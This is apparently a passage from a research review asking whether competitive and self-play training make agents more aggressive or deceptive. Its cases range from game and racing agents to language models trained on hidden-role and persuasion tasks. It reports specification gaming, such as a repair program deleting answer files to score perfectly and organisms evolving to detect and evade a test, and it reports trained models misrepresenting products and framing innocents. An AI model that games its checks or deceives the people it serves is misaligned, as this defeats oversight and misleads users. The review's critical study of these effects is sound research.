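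Early in training, OpenAI Five used a high-risk attacking strategy, seeking large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. If it gained an early advantage, it won in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided the fights, OpenAI Five fell behind, had no way to recover, and lost, often after more than 45 minutes.

Later versions still fought in large groups and put heavy pressure on opponents when they were well ahead. But when they were behind, they avoided fights and gathered resources, which can be the better choice in Dota 2 because it lets a losing team catch up. The final version also attacked with badly wounded heroes when people tend to be cautious. Berner and colleagues attribute this to precise judgment about when the risk was worth it.

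The most reckless play therefore came early in training, as with the rushes in AlphaStar's league, and further training moved the system closer to human play. This is evidence against steady escalation, but it isn't strong, because it rests on comments from human players. Berner and colleagues summarise those comments only in broad terms, and don't count fights or measure how much the results varied.

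They also warn that the reward probably influenced the style of play. Besides winning, it counted events such as heroes dying and teams collecting resources, and it subtracted whatever the other team earned. The early preference for fighting may have come from those extra points rather than from competition.

### Falling creatures and crashing opponents

Researchers in simulated evolution had seen strange tactics decades earlier. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows creatures made of blocks that he bred to swim, walk, jump, follow a target or compete for a green cube. In the cube contests of 1994, two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. A creature's score was essentially

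1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ is its own final distance from the cube and d₂ is its opponent's. A creature 1 unit away whose opponent is 3 units away scores 1.5. If it shoves the opponent back to 9 units, it scores 1.8. It was winning anyway, so the shove might look like needless harm, but the score pays for it, much as backgammon pays extra for a gammon.

Some competitors grew very tall and won by falling onto the cube. To discourage this, taller creatures had to start farther back. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar trick in the walking experiments, where there was no opponent. Creatures there were scored on their average speed over the ground, and tall, rigid ones did well by toppling over, some with a somersault.

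Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that won games by crashing its opponents. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, a neural network produced by simulated evolution, could choose very distant squares. It won many games by opening with such a move, because the opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

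This exploits a flaw, and most players would also consider it a breach of norms. But it is poor evidence for an arms race, because most of the other entries were conventional search programs and nothing in the account suggests that they adapted. Evolution found a fixed weakness, much as the adversary did against a frozen KataGo.

Several of the most drastic exploits in the collection involved no opponent. One program was supposed to repair faulty software and was scored on how closely its output matched files of correct answers. It deleted the files, which gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores. In a simulation of aircraft landings, the evolved controllers applied so much force that its value overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

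In another of these stories, the researcher acted as the adapting opponent, since each of his fixes changed which organisms survived. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying. When he made the inputs random, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some slipped through the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates across whole lineages.

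### An attacker that designs its own army

A more recent experiment, Hill's *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), comes close to the comparison that most of these cases lack. Hill trained an attacker against a team of four defenders on a board with ten lanes. The attacker uses energy to create units, choosing each one's lane, speed, health and weapons, and stronger units require disproportionately more energy. The units then advance by fixed rules. The attacker wins if a unit crosses the board or any defender dies.

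Within 500 games, the attacker had learned to rush fast, weak units past the defenders, shield a damaging unit by placing a tough one in front of it, and attack on both sides of the board at once. The defenders learned to spread out across lanes or concentrate their fire on a single lane.

Hill also trained an attacker against defenders that acted at random and never learned. It attacked on both sides in 13.7% of games, compared with 94.0% for the attacker whose opponents were learning. For the shield tactic, the figures were 21.2% and 98.2%.

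Part of this gap comes from the length of the games. Games against random defenders lasted only 14 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned. The co-trained attacker attacked on both sides 4.85 times a game. If those attacks were spread evenly and independently, a 14-step game would include at least one about 56% of the time. That is far above 13.7%, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the attacker's energy limit rises during a game, so in a short game it has less chance to have enough energy for several units.

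The random defenders played badly as well as being unable to learn. An attacker that wins in 14 steps with simple units doesn't need a shield. Training attackers against skilled defenders that stay fixed would show whether the tactics require an opponent that adapts or only one that plays well.

Even if the tactics Hill counted do require one, they are signs of skill, because shielding a unit or dividing the defence shows none of the four features. Using the fast, weak units comes closest to a high-risk attack, but Hill gives no figures for how often the attacker used them.

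### The trouble with striking cases

These experiments are well known because their results were surprising. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which agents simply got better at the task.

Suppose researchers ran 1,000 experiments with competing agents and 200 without an opponent, and 5% of each kind produced a memorable exploit. Someone collecting stories of these exploits would find 50 from the competitive experiments and 10 from the others, even though competition had no effect on the rate. Such stories can show that an exploit is possible, but not how common it is or whether competition makes it more likely.

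Exploits may also be much more common than the literature suggests, whether or not the agent has an opponent. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and carry on, so they often go unpublished.

Most of these researchers didn't set out to measure aggression. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, which is good evidence that strategies changed but poor evidence of how hostile they were. The Gathering researchers are an exception, because they counted how often agents fired at each other. The hide-and-seek results are strong evidence that competing agents can set one another harder tasks. The evidence that their strategies also become more aggressive is much weaker, and in OpenAI Five, the riskiest style faded, according to observers' descriptions of early and late play.

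## What happened when competitive training was applied to racing, air combat and driving?

Racing drivers, fighter pilots and motorists all follow rules that a reward for winning does not cover. Some are precise, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in training fights, while others are matters of etiquette that judges settle case by case. Researchers who train agents for these tasks have to decide how heavily to penalize collisions, and their choices have differed widely.

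### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI developed to race the best human players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In top-level races, human stewards review contact between cars and decide who must slow down in certain parts of the track as a penalty. They tolerate a little accidental contact. Because the rules are ambiguous and the stewards consider the context, the researchers couldn't simply copy the rulebook into the reward.

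The reward was a weighted sum of several terms, including points for progress around the track and penalties for leaving it or hitting a wall. Within a day or two, training on these terms made the agent faster than 95% of the human players in a reference group, but it didn't teach the agent to race against other cars. When the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect progress points without risking a crash.

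The researchers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it. The penalty encouraged the agent to defend its position and stopped it from earning points by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking again. But a reward for overtaking also gives an agent a reason to push rivals aside, so they penalised collisions too.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
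|---|---|---|
| Any collision | the agent touches another car, whoever is at fault | fixed |
| Rear-end | the agent hits a car in front of it | grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind | fixed; used on one of three tracks |

Wurman and colleagues penalised the agent for every collision, regardless of fault, as a compromise. They had tried penalising it according to its share of the blame, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The researchers don't explain why. Perhaps the agents learned to cause collisions that counted as the other driver's fault.

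Increasing the penalty for any collision caused the opposite problem on Sarthe, the fastest track, where the agent became very timid. Suppose overtaking earns 2 points. If a collision deducts 5, the agent gains on average from any attempt with less than a 40% chance of contact. If a collision deducts 50, the chance must be below 4%, which may rule out most ordinary racing. The penalty for unsporting collisions avoids some of this timidity because it deducts extra points only for the worst kinds of contact.

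### Why the opponents mattered

Racing only against its own copies left GT Sophy badly prepared to race people. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and if the agent is following closely, it will run into the back of the car and get a penalty. The researchers therefore trained it against a mix of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the game's own, relatively slow computer drivers.

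An agent that trained only against the game's own drivers became too aggressive, while one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The first result doesn't fit well with the idea that an arms race produces aggression, because the game's drivers don't learn.

The researchers also tested the effect of rewards by removing parts of the collision penalties and racing each resulting agent against copies of the final GT Sophy. They counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might punish. Agents without the full penalties were notably more aggressive.

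In July 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars lost 86–70 to four of the world's best players. The agent won all three time trials at the same event, so lack of speed was probably not the reason. The researchers then improved the training, enlarged the network, adjusted some of the rewards and assembled a better mix of opponents. GT Sophy won the rematch in October 104–52. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell from the scores how much the collision penalties or the new opponents contributed.

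How aggressively GT Sophy drove also depended partly on which trained agents people chose. A committee compared many saved versions on speed and collisions, and test drivers tried the shortlisted ones. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team used a version that started well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

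### Racing drones and the price of a crash

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones to race each other through a series of gates. They describe the objective as winning the race, but the reward has several parts. A drone gets 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 points for a crash that ends its race, 0.1 for lesser contact and a small amount for sharp turning commands. The two agents had separate networks and learned at the same time.

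The penalty for a crash is small compared with the reward for first place. Suppose a drone in second place is approaching the last gate of a lap. It earns 5 points for passing the gate safely in second place, earns 60 for getting there first, and loses 2 for crashing. If an attempt to overtake has probability p of success and otherwise ends in a crash, it is worth 60p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which exceeds 5 when p is above about 11%. With a crash penalty of 50 points, p would have to exceed 50%. This calculation leaves out the rewards from later laps, which a crashed drone also loses.

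The drones learned to overtake and block, although the reward had no term for either. In one real race, the leader swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the gate's frame. The manoeuvre protected a narrow lead, so it is hard to argue that it caused more damage than winning required.

The drones also took more risks when they had a rival to beat. On the harder of two tracks, an agent reached 9.9 m/s against a competitive rival and 8.7 m/s once the rival had crashed, and its speed through the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 m/s. With no rival left, flying faster could no longer earn the agent extra points for being first.

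Pasumarti and colleagues also trained a drone alone with the same reward. On the harder track with obstacles, it finished none of its 50 three-lap runs. Across all tracks and opponents in simulation, drones trained with a rival won an average of 91% of their races. However, a drone flying alone is presumably always in the lead, so it gets full points at each gate however slowly it flies. The rival therefore changed which behavior was rewarded, as well as adapting to the learner. Training a drone against a fast rival that doesn't learn would separate these effects.

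The agents flew real 32-gram drones without further training. On the easier track, their average speed differed from the simulation by 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.76 m/s for a drone that had trained alone with a reward for approaching the next gate. They also crashed less often than that drone. But there were only three real races for each pair of methods. One opponent's erratic flying led the competitive agent to crash in all three of their races, twice when it had a clear lead. Like the simulated wrestlers that failed against unfamiliar opponents, the agent had adapted to a particular kind of rival.

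### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

In August 2020, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s in close combat using only guns. The eight competing teams had first flown against five programs from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Host's *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won the tournament, and its agent then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits the agent's "aggressive and precise maneuvers".

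Heron trained the agent by reinforcement learning but kept some details of its method private. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the training involved more than 4 billion simulations. *ai versus ace* calls them 4 billion dogfights and equates them with about 12 years of combat experience. But 12 years is about 380 million seconds, so each dogfight would have lasted about a tenth of a second. 4 billion is probably the number of simulation steps.

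In the early rounds, the agent would turn towards its opponent at once, fly straight at it while firing, and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the aircraft sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding. In practice fights, US pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly.

Flying head-on at an opponent broke the norms of human training, and in a real aircraft it would have been a high-risk attack. In the simulation, the worst outcome of a collision was losing the fight. The organisers did impose other limits, such as requiring the agent to stay within g-forces that a human pilot could withstand. The agent was also an exceptionally good shot, which makes a head-on attack less risky when both aircraft have only guns.

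The 5–0 result is weak evidence of whether competition made the agent more aggressive. The agent could not learn during the contest, while the human pilot changed his tactics and survived longer in each round. Determining whether the head-on attacks came from an arms race would require knowing the agent's training opponents, its reward, and how often earlier versions attacked this way.

DARPA later moved the research to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. In September 2023, an X-62A under AI control flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. With people on board, the designers could no longer treat a collision as a lost game. But safe flight would not by itself show that training had made the agent less aggressive, because other software might block dangerous commands or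 a pilot might intervene.

### Self-play that produced careful drivers

Road traffic provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that self-play breeds aggression. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained agents at Apple on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 agents into each world. Cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians all used the same neural network, so every agent learned among copies of itself.

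The driving agents earned reward for reaching their destinations and for keeping to the centre and direction of their lane. They lost reward for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or braking too sharply. No agent gained reward simply because another did worse. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most self-play successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably general-sum.

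Each agent had its own randomly chosen weights for these terms. The network received them as an input, but agents couldn't see one another's weights. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a small number were willing to drive against traffic. The designers could change an agent's driving style after training by changing these weights, with no further learning. Reckless driving in this system therefore depended on an agent's weights, and competition didn't lead all the agents to it.

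The driving agents became safer with more training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested them on a highway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions but mostly failed to merge. After 100 billion, they all reliably got through without incident.

The researchers then set every driver's weights to put safety first, reduced the random variation in how vehicles moved and let the agents adjust their controls more often. Under these conditions, agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. These figures aren't directly comparable with the agents'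 record, because human drivers share the road with careless drivers and cope with real weather, faulty vehicles and imperfect vision.

Tests among other kinds of traffic are more informative. In 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded human driving, the agent had 187 collisions. Its developers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of them. In the rest, either a simple program controlling another vehicle made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the agent, or the scenario began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. Even if some of these judgements are too generous, 187 collisions is a low total.

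### Does the cost of damage explain the difference?

Theory suggests that larger crash penalties should make agents less aggressive, since agents in the Hawk–Dove game fight less when the penalty for injury is larger. The results broadly agree with this. GT Sophy became more aggressive when collision penalties were removed, and drones with a small crash penalty flew aggressively against a rival. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so a fair test has to vary the penalty within a single task.

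Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) ran something close to such a test in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each driver a random collision coefficient C between 0 and 1. A driver that collided at v metres per second lost C(1 + 0.1v) points. At 10 m/s, a driver with C = 0.1 lost 0.2 points, less than the 0.25 it earned for reaching its next waypoint, while a driver with C = 1 lost 2 points, as much as it earned for reaching eight waypoints. For drivers with C of at least 0.5, a collision also ended the drive, so they lost all later rewards.

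Towards the end of training, pairs in which both drivers had a coefficient below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. At least one driver with a coefficient below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would be expected to include one. Because the coefficients were random and the drivers shared one network, this is good evidence that the lower coefficient itself led to more collisions.

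The effect had limits. When one driver had a low collision coefficient, changing the other's made hardly any difference to how often they crashed. Raising a separate coefficient for hitting the edge of the road reduced those accidents until it reached about 0.25, but further increases had no visible effect.

A large penalty for damage also doesn't teach an agent how people expect it to drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave agents +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The agents could still drive aggressively, squeezing through narrow gaps instead of waiting for others to pass. This may work well among copies of the same agent, because each copy has learned how the others will respond.

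Among replayed human traffic, these self-play agents caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the agents for choosing actions to which it assigned a low probability. The collision rate fell to 0.7%, although the penalty for collisions hadn't changed. However, the agents left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. The test also has a weakness, because replayed vehicles follow their recorded paths and can't react to the agent.

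The driving agents in Tartu likewise avoided accidents without learning who should give way. Sisask and colleagues arranged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. A line on the side road meant that the car there should yield. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the agents changed the outcome only once. The reward included nothing for yielding correctly, so the agents had little reason to learn the rule.

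Adding a penalty for each missing rule can create new loopholes. The Tartu agents lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some agents swerved around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the rest occurred because the training and the test defined a violation differently. The exploit didn't require an arms race, since traffic lights don't adapt. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising agents that drive through the junction while the light is red. They don't yet have a similar remedy for failures to give way, because they haven't found a general method for deciding whether a driver yielded.

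## Do language models trained to win against one another become more deceptive or hostile?

When language models compete in a text game, every move is a message, so a model trained to win can learn to mislead. It usually earns nothing for honesty, just as the drivers in Tartu earned nothing for giving way. Of the four features of aggression, breach of norms best describes deception, but only where the participants expect honesty, so it doesn't apply to a bluff in poker.

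### Two copies and a secret word

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, had two copies of a language model play Adversarial Taboo. One copy, the attacker, knows a secret word and tries to get the other, the defender, to say it unawares, without saying the word itself. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess, winning if the guess is right and losing if it is wrong. If neither side wins within five turns, the game is a draw. A program can find the winner by searching the text for the word, so the method needs no human or AI judge.

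The training, which the researchers call SPAG, has four steps.

1. The model learns to imitate games that GPT-4 played against itself, so that it follows the rules.
2. A frozen copy of the model plays both roles, with a different secret word in each game.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its network, to make the winners' messages more likely. It ignores the losers' messages.
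4. The updated model replaces the frozen copy, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. The researchers did this for three rounds.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to play three games against itself: noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker, and a simple negotiation. The model learned from new games throughout training. Some roles are easier to win from than others, so the researchers kept a running average b of the reward R for each role in each game, and trained the model on R − b. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth +1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses this kind of training for safety, with one model playing both attacker and defender so that it learns to resist harmful requests.

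SPAG and SPIRAL were both attempts to improve reasoning, and both worked to some extent. SPAG raised the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, from 49.2 to 52.6 on eight benchmarks. Imitating GPT-4 and then training on ordinary instructions gave 51.2, so self-play probably accounts for only part of the gain. SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model gave 39.7%.

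SPIRAL also compared self-play with training against opponents that don't learn, which many of the earlier experiments did not do. Training against an adapting opponent did help, but the improvement was in skill. A model trained against a fixed version of Google's Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's habits.

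Neither experiment shows whether the models became more deceptive. Cheng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their models learned to cheat or bluff. Their win rates also leave out games in which a player broke the rules, where cheating would have been easiest to see.

In SPIRAL, a model trained on all three games won 84.0% of its games of Truth and Deception, which it had never played in training, up from 49.6% before. But a model trained only on noughts and crosses, where nobody can bluff because both players see the whole board, won 79.9%. The standard version of the model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, won 75.5% without any of this game training. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from following the game better, and little from practice at lying.

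### Games that reward deception

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The hidden players can hardly win without deceiving the others, so lying is part of playing the game. The more important question is whether a model that learns to lie in these games also lies elsewhere.

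Language models can do well at this kind of deception without competitive training. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) ran 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents and asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate on these games than on 28 games between people. The GPT-4o agents may have been better at blending in, but people may also just be easier for GPT-4 Turbo to read.

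Training on a hidden-role game can also reward honesty. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play the crewmates in Among Us, who have to find an imposter. They polled the crewmates between messages on whom they would vote for. A message earned reward if it raised the other crewmates' average confidence in the correct suspect, for example from 30% to 50%. Crewmates trained this way won twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning, and they learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence. They became more confrontational in a sense, but the reward favoured true accusations.

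In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to play both sides of hidden-role games. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated stronger models in games those models had won. It then learned from wins and losses in three hidden-role games. It played one seat, frozen copies of itself played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that was not being trained, played the opposing team. The researchers tested it on these three games and three new ones, against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training.

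| Side played | Opponent | Win rate after imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, which must find the hidden players | Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority | unfamiliar model | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side, which must avoid discovery | Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side | unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

The model got much better at hiding from Gemma but no better at hiding from the unfamiliar model, although its ability to find hidden players did carry over. It seems to have learned which stories worked on Gemma, much as the adversary in Go learned KataGo's weaknesses. The hidden side's results also got worse between 180 and 240 updates, so longer training didn't steadily make the model better at deceiving. Win rates measure deception only indirectly, though, and He and colleagues found that trained agents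 more often framed players they knew to be innocent.

They also tested the models outside the games, which few studies have done. They used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal bad news from the person it is talking to. After training, the models stated falsehoods less often and concealed or equivocated more often. So the training affected an unrelated task, but it changed the kind of deception, which is different from making the models more deceptive overall. The result doesn't point to an arms race either, because the opponent never adapted in the main experiment.

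### Competing for customers, votes and attention

The most direct evidence that competition makes language models less honest comes from a simulated market in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

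A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, politician or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, and each chose the version it preferred. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. In the second, text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both versions.

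El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. The trained models scored between 0.1 and 7.5 percentage points above 50%, the score that would mean the audience had no preference. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback.

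| Content flagged | Qwen | Llama | Average relative change | Same, with a second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9%, 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.4%, 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7%, 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 24.5%, 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7%, 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4%, 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6%, 1.7%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4% | +22% | −6% |
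| Disinformation on social media | 1.7%, 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 6.6%, 5.5% | +71% | +9% |

With the first audience, nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour got worse. Qwen's disinformation on social media had the largest relative rise, increasing by 188.6% with text feedback, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. More than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches to about 15.

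The paper's abstract makes the link between winning and deceiving look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. In the version with that sales gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model.

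Some results also count against the idea that the models won by deceiving. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57%, but its sales rose only 0.08 points. Llama became more popular on social media while producing less disinformation.

#### How far to trust the audience and the judge

The second audience had demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town) instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in elections didn't, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou therefore regard the effects on populism and misrepresentation as robust and the others as dependent on the audience.

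In El and Zou's example prompts, the shoppers read two pitches and choose a product with nothing to check the claims against, so the seller faces no penalty for a false claim. This resembles a Hawk–Dove game in which injury doesn't reduce a player's payoff. A real market with refunds, reviews and lawsuits might produce different results, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabricated information.

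People preferred one trained model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness was real, though the statistical test treats the choices as independent when only 38 people made them. The result doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches.

The automated judge also used broad definitions. It counted any number that wasn't in the source as "disinformation", including a bombing's death toll given as 80 instead of "at least 78". It counted phrases such as "take back" as "populism", though these may be divisive without being false. The researchers compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 20 messages for each kind of content, and the two mostly agreed, but 20 messages are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of a few percent. That matters when the behaviour appears in only 1% or 2% of messages. False alarms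 would affect the trained and untrained models about equally, unless training had changed the style in a way that triggered them.

#### Why this isn't self-play

El and Zou's models competed only in the sense that an audience chose between two messages. Neither message was written in response to the other, and the audience never learned to spot false claims. Each model also trained only once, so there were no later rounds in which deception could escalate. The experiment is reasonably good evidence that rewarding a model for winning over an audience can make it somewhat less honest. One could test whether a rival makes this worse by training a second model on audience ratings of single messages and comparing the two models.

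### Steering a rival that is still learning

In self-play, each side usually treats its opponent as part of the environment. Opponent shaping, the approach behind LOLA and M-FOS, also accounts for how the opponent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach for language models.

In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of copies of the small model Gemma-2-2b-it on repeated games with two possible moves. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, using its total reward from all of them. It also saw a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn to give up points early on if this made the other model easier to exploit later.

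| Game | Average reward per round, two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up always defecting. The shaper cooperated less and less during training, and by the end it defected almost every time while its opponent kept cooperating. This is strange because the opponent could have earned a payoff of at least 1 a round by defecting. Perhaps it had almost stopped trying defection by the time the shaper stopped cooperating. In a separate test, the extra information about past outcomes wasn't enough to produce the effect.

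Chicken has much the same structure as Hawk–Dove. Without a shaper, it was random which model went straight and which swerved. The shaper began swerving much less often early in training, and its opponent learned to give way.

The same method produced cooperation when the rewards favoured it. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper learned to hunt stags. The shaper also produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma after the researchers raised its own reward for mutual cooperation. The shaper's rewards determined how it used its ability to influence a learning rival, so that ability isn't hostile in itself.

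Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and each move was a single word or letter. Models that could make promises or threats might be better at shaping others or at resisting being shaped.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

If self-play leads models away from what people expect, one remedy is to penalise them for moving too far from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. An attack often needs another player's support, so players have to cooperate with their rivals. In the no-press version, they can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

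An equilibrium strategy for two-player poker can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. There is no such guarantee in Diplomacy, because a player's results depend on who helps whom. Copies of an agent that train together can develop their own conventions for cooperating, as the laser-tag agents did, and a person who doesn't know these conventions may mistake an offer of support for a threat. Bakhtin and colleagues say that self-play alone is therefore not enough for games that involve cooperating with people.

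They first trained a policy to imitate human players, then pulled the reward-seeking policy towards it. A standard way to do this is to maximise

E[u] − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

where E[u] is the expected reward, π(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a, τ(a) is the probability that the human-like policy would choose it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ).

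Suppose people keep an alliance 80% of the time and break it 20% of the time, and keeping it is worth 1.0 while breaking it is worth 1.2. Without a penalty for departing from human behavior, the agent always breaks the alliance. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.05, it breaks the alliance 93% of the time, and with λ = 1, 23% of the time. A strong penalty therefore keeps the agent close to the human rate unless breaking the alliance is worth much more than keeping it.

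In Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two agents trained this way had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Cornelisse and colleagues' driving agents, which lost reward for unlikely human actions, were also more compatible with human traffic. But the tournament scores don't show how often the agents betrayed their allies. Players couldn't send messages, so the tournament also can't show whether the penalty would make a model more honest in what it says.

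The penalty's usefulness also depends on the behaviour it preserves. He and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep their models close to a policy that had learned from winning players, including winners on the hidden side. Those players had a strong incentive to deceive, so staying close to their behaviour would do little to discourage lying.

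## Does training attacker and defender language models together produce ever stronger attacks?

Companies red team their language models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses before somebody else does. The attacker can be a person or a second language model. If the model under attack also learns from each successful attack, the two compete much like the hiders and seekers in OpenAI's simulated arena. Attackers trained this way have become stronger, though often within a few types of attack, and in the smaller experiments the competition eventually stabilized.

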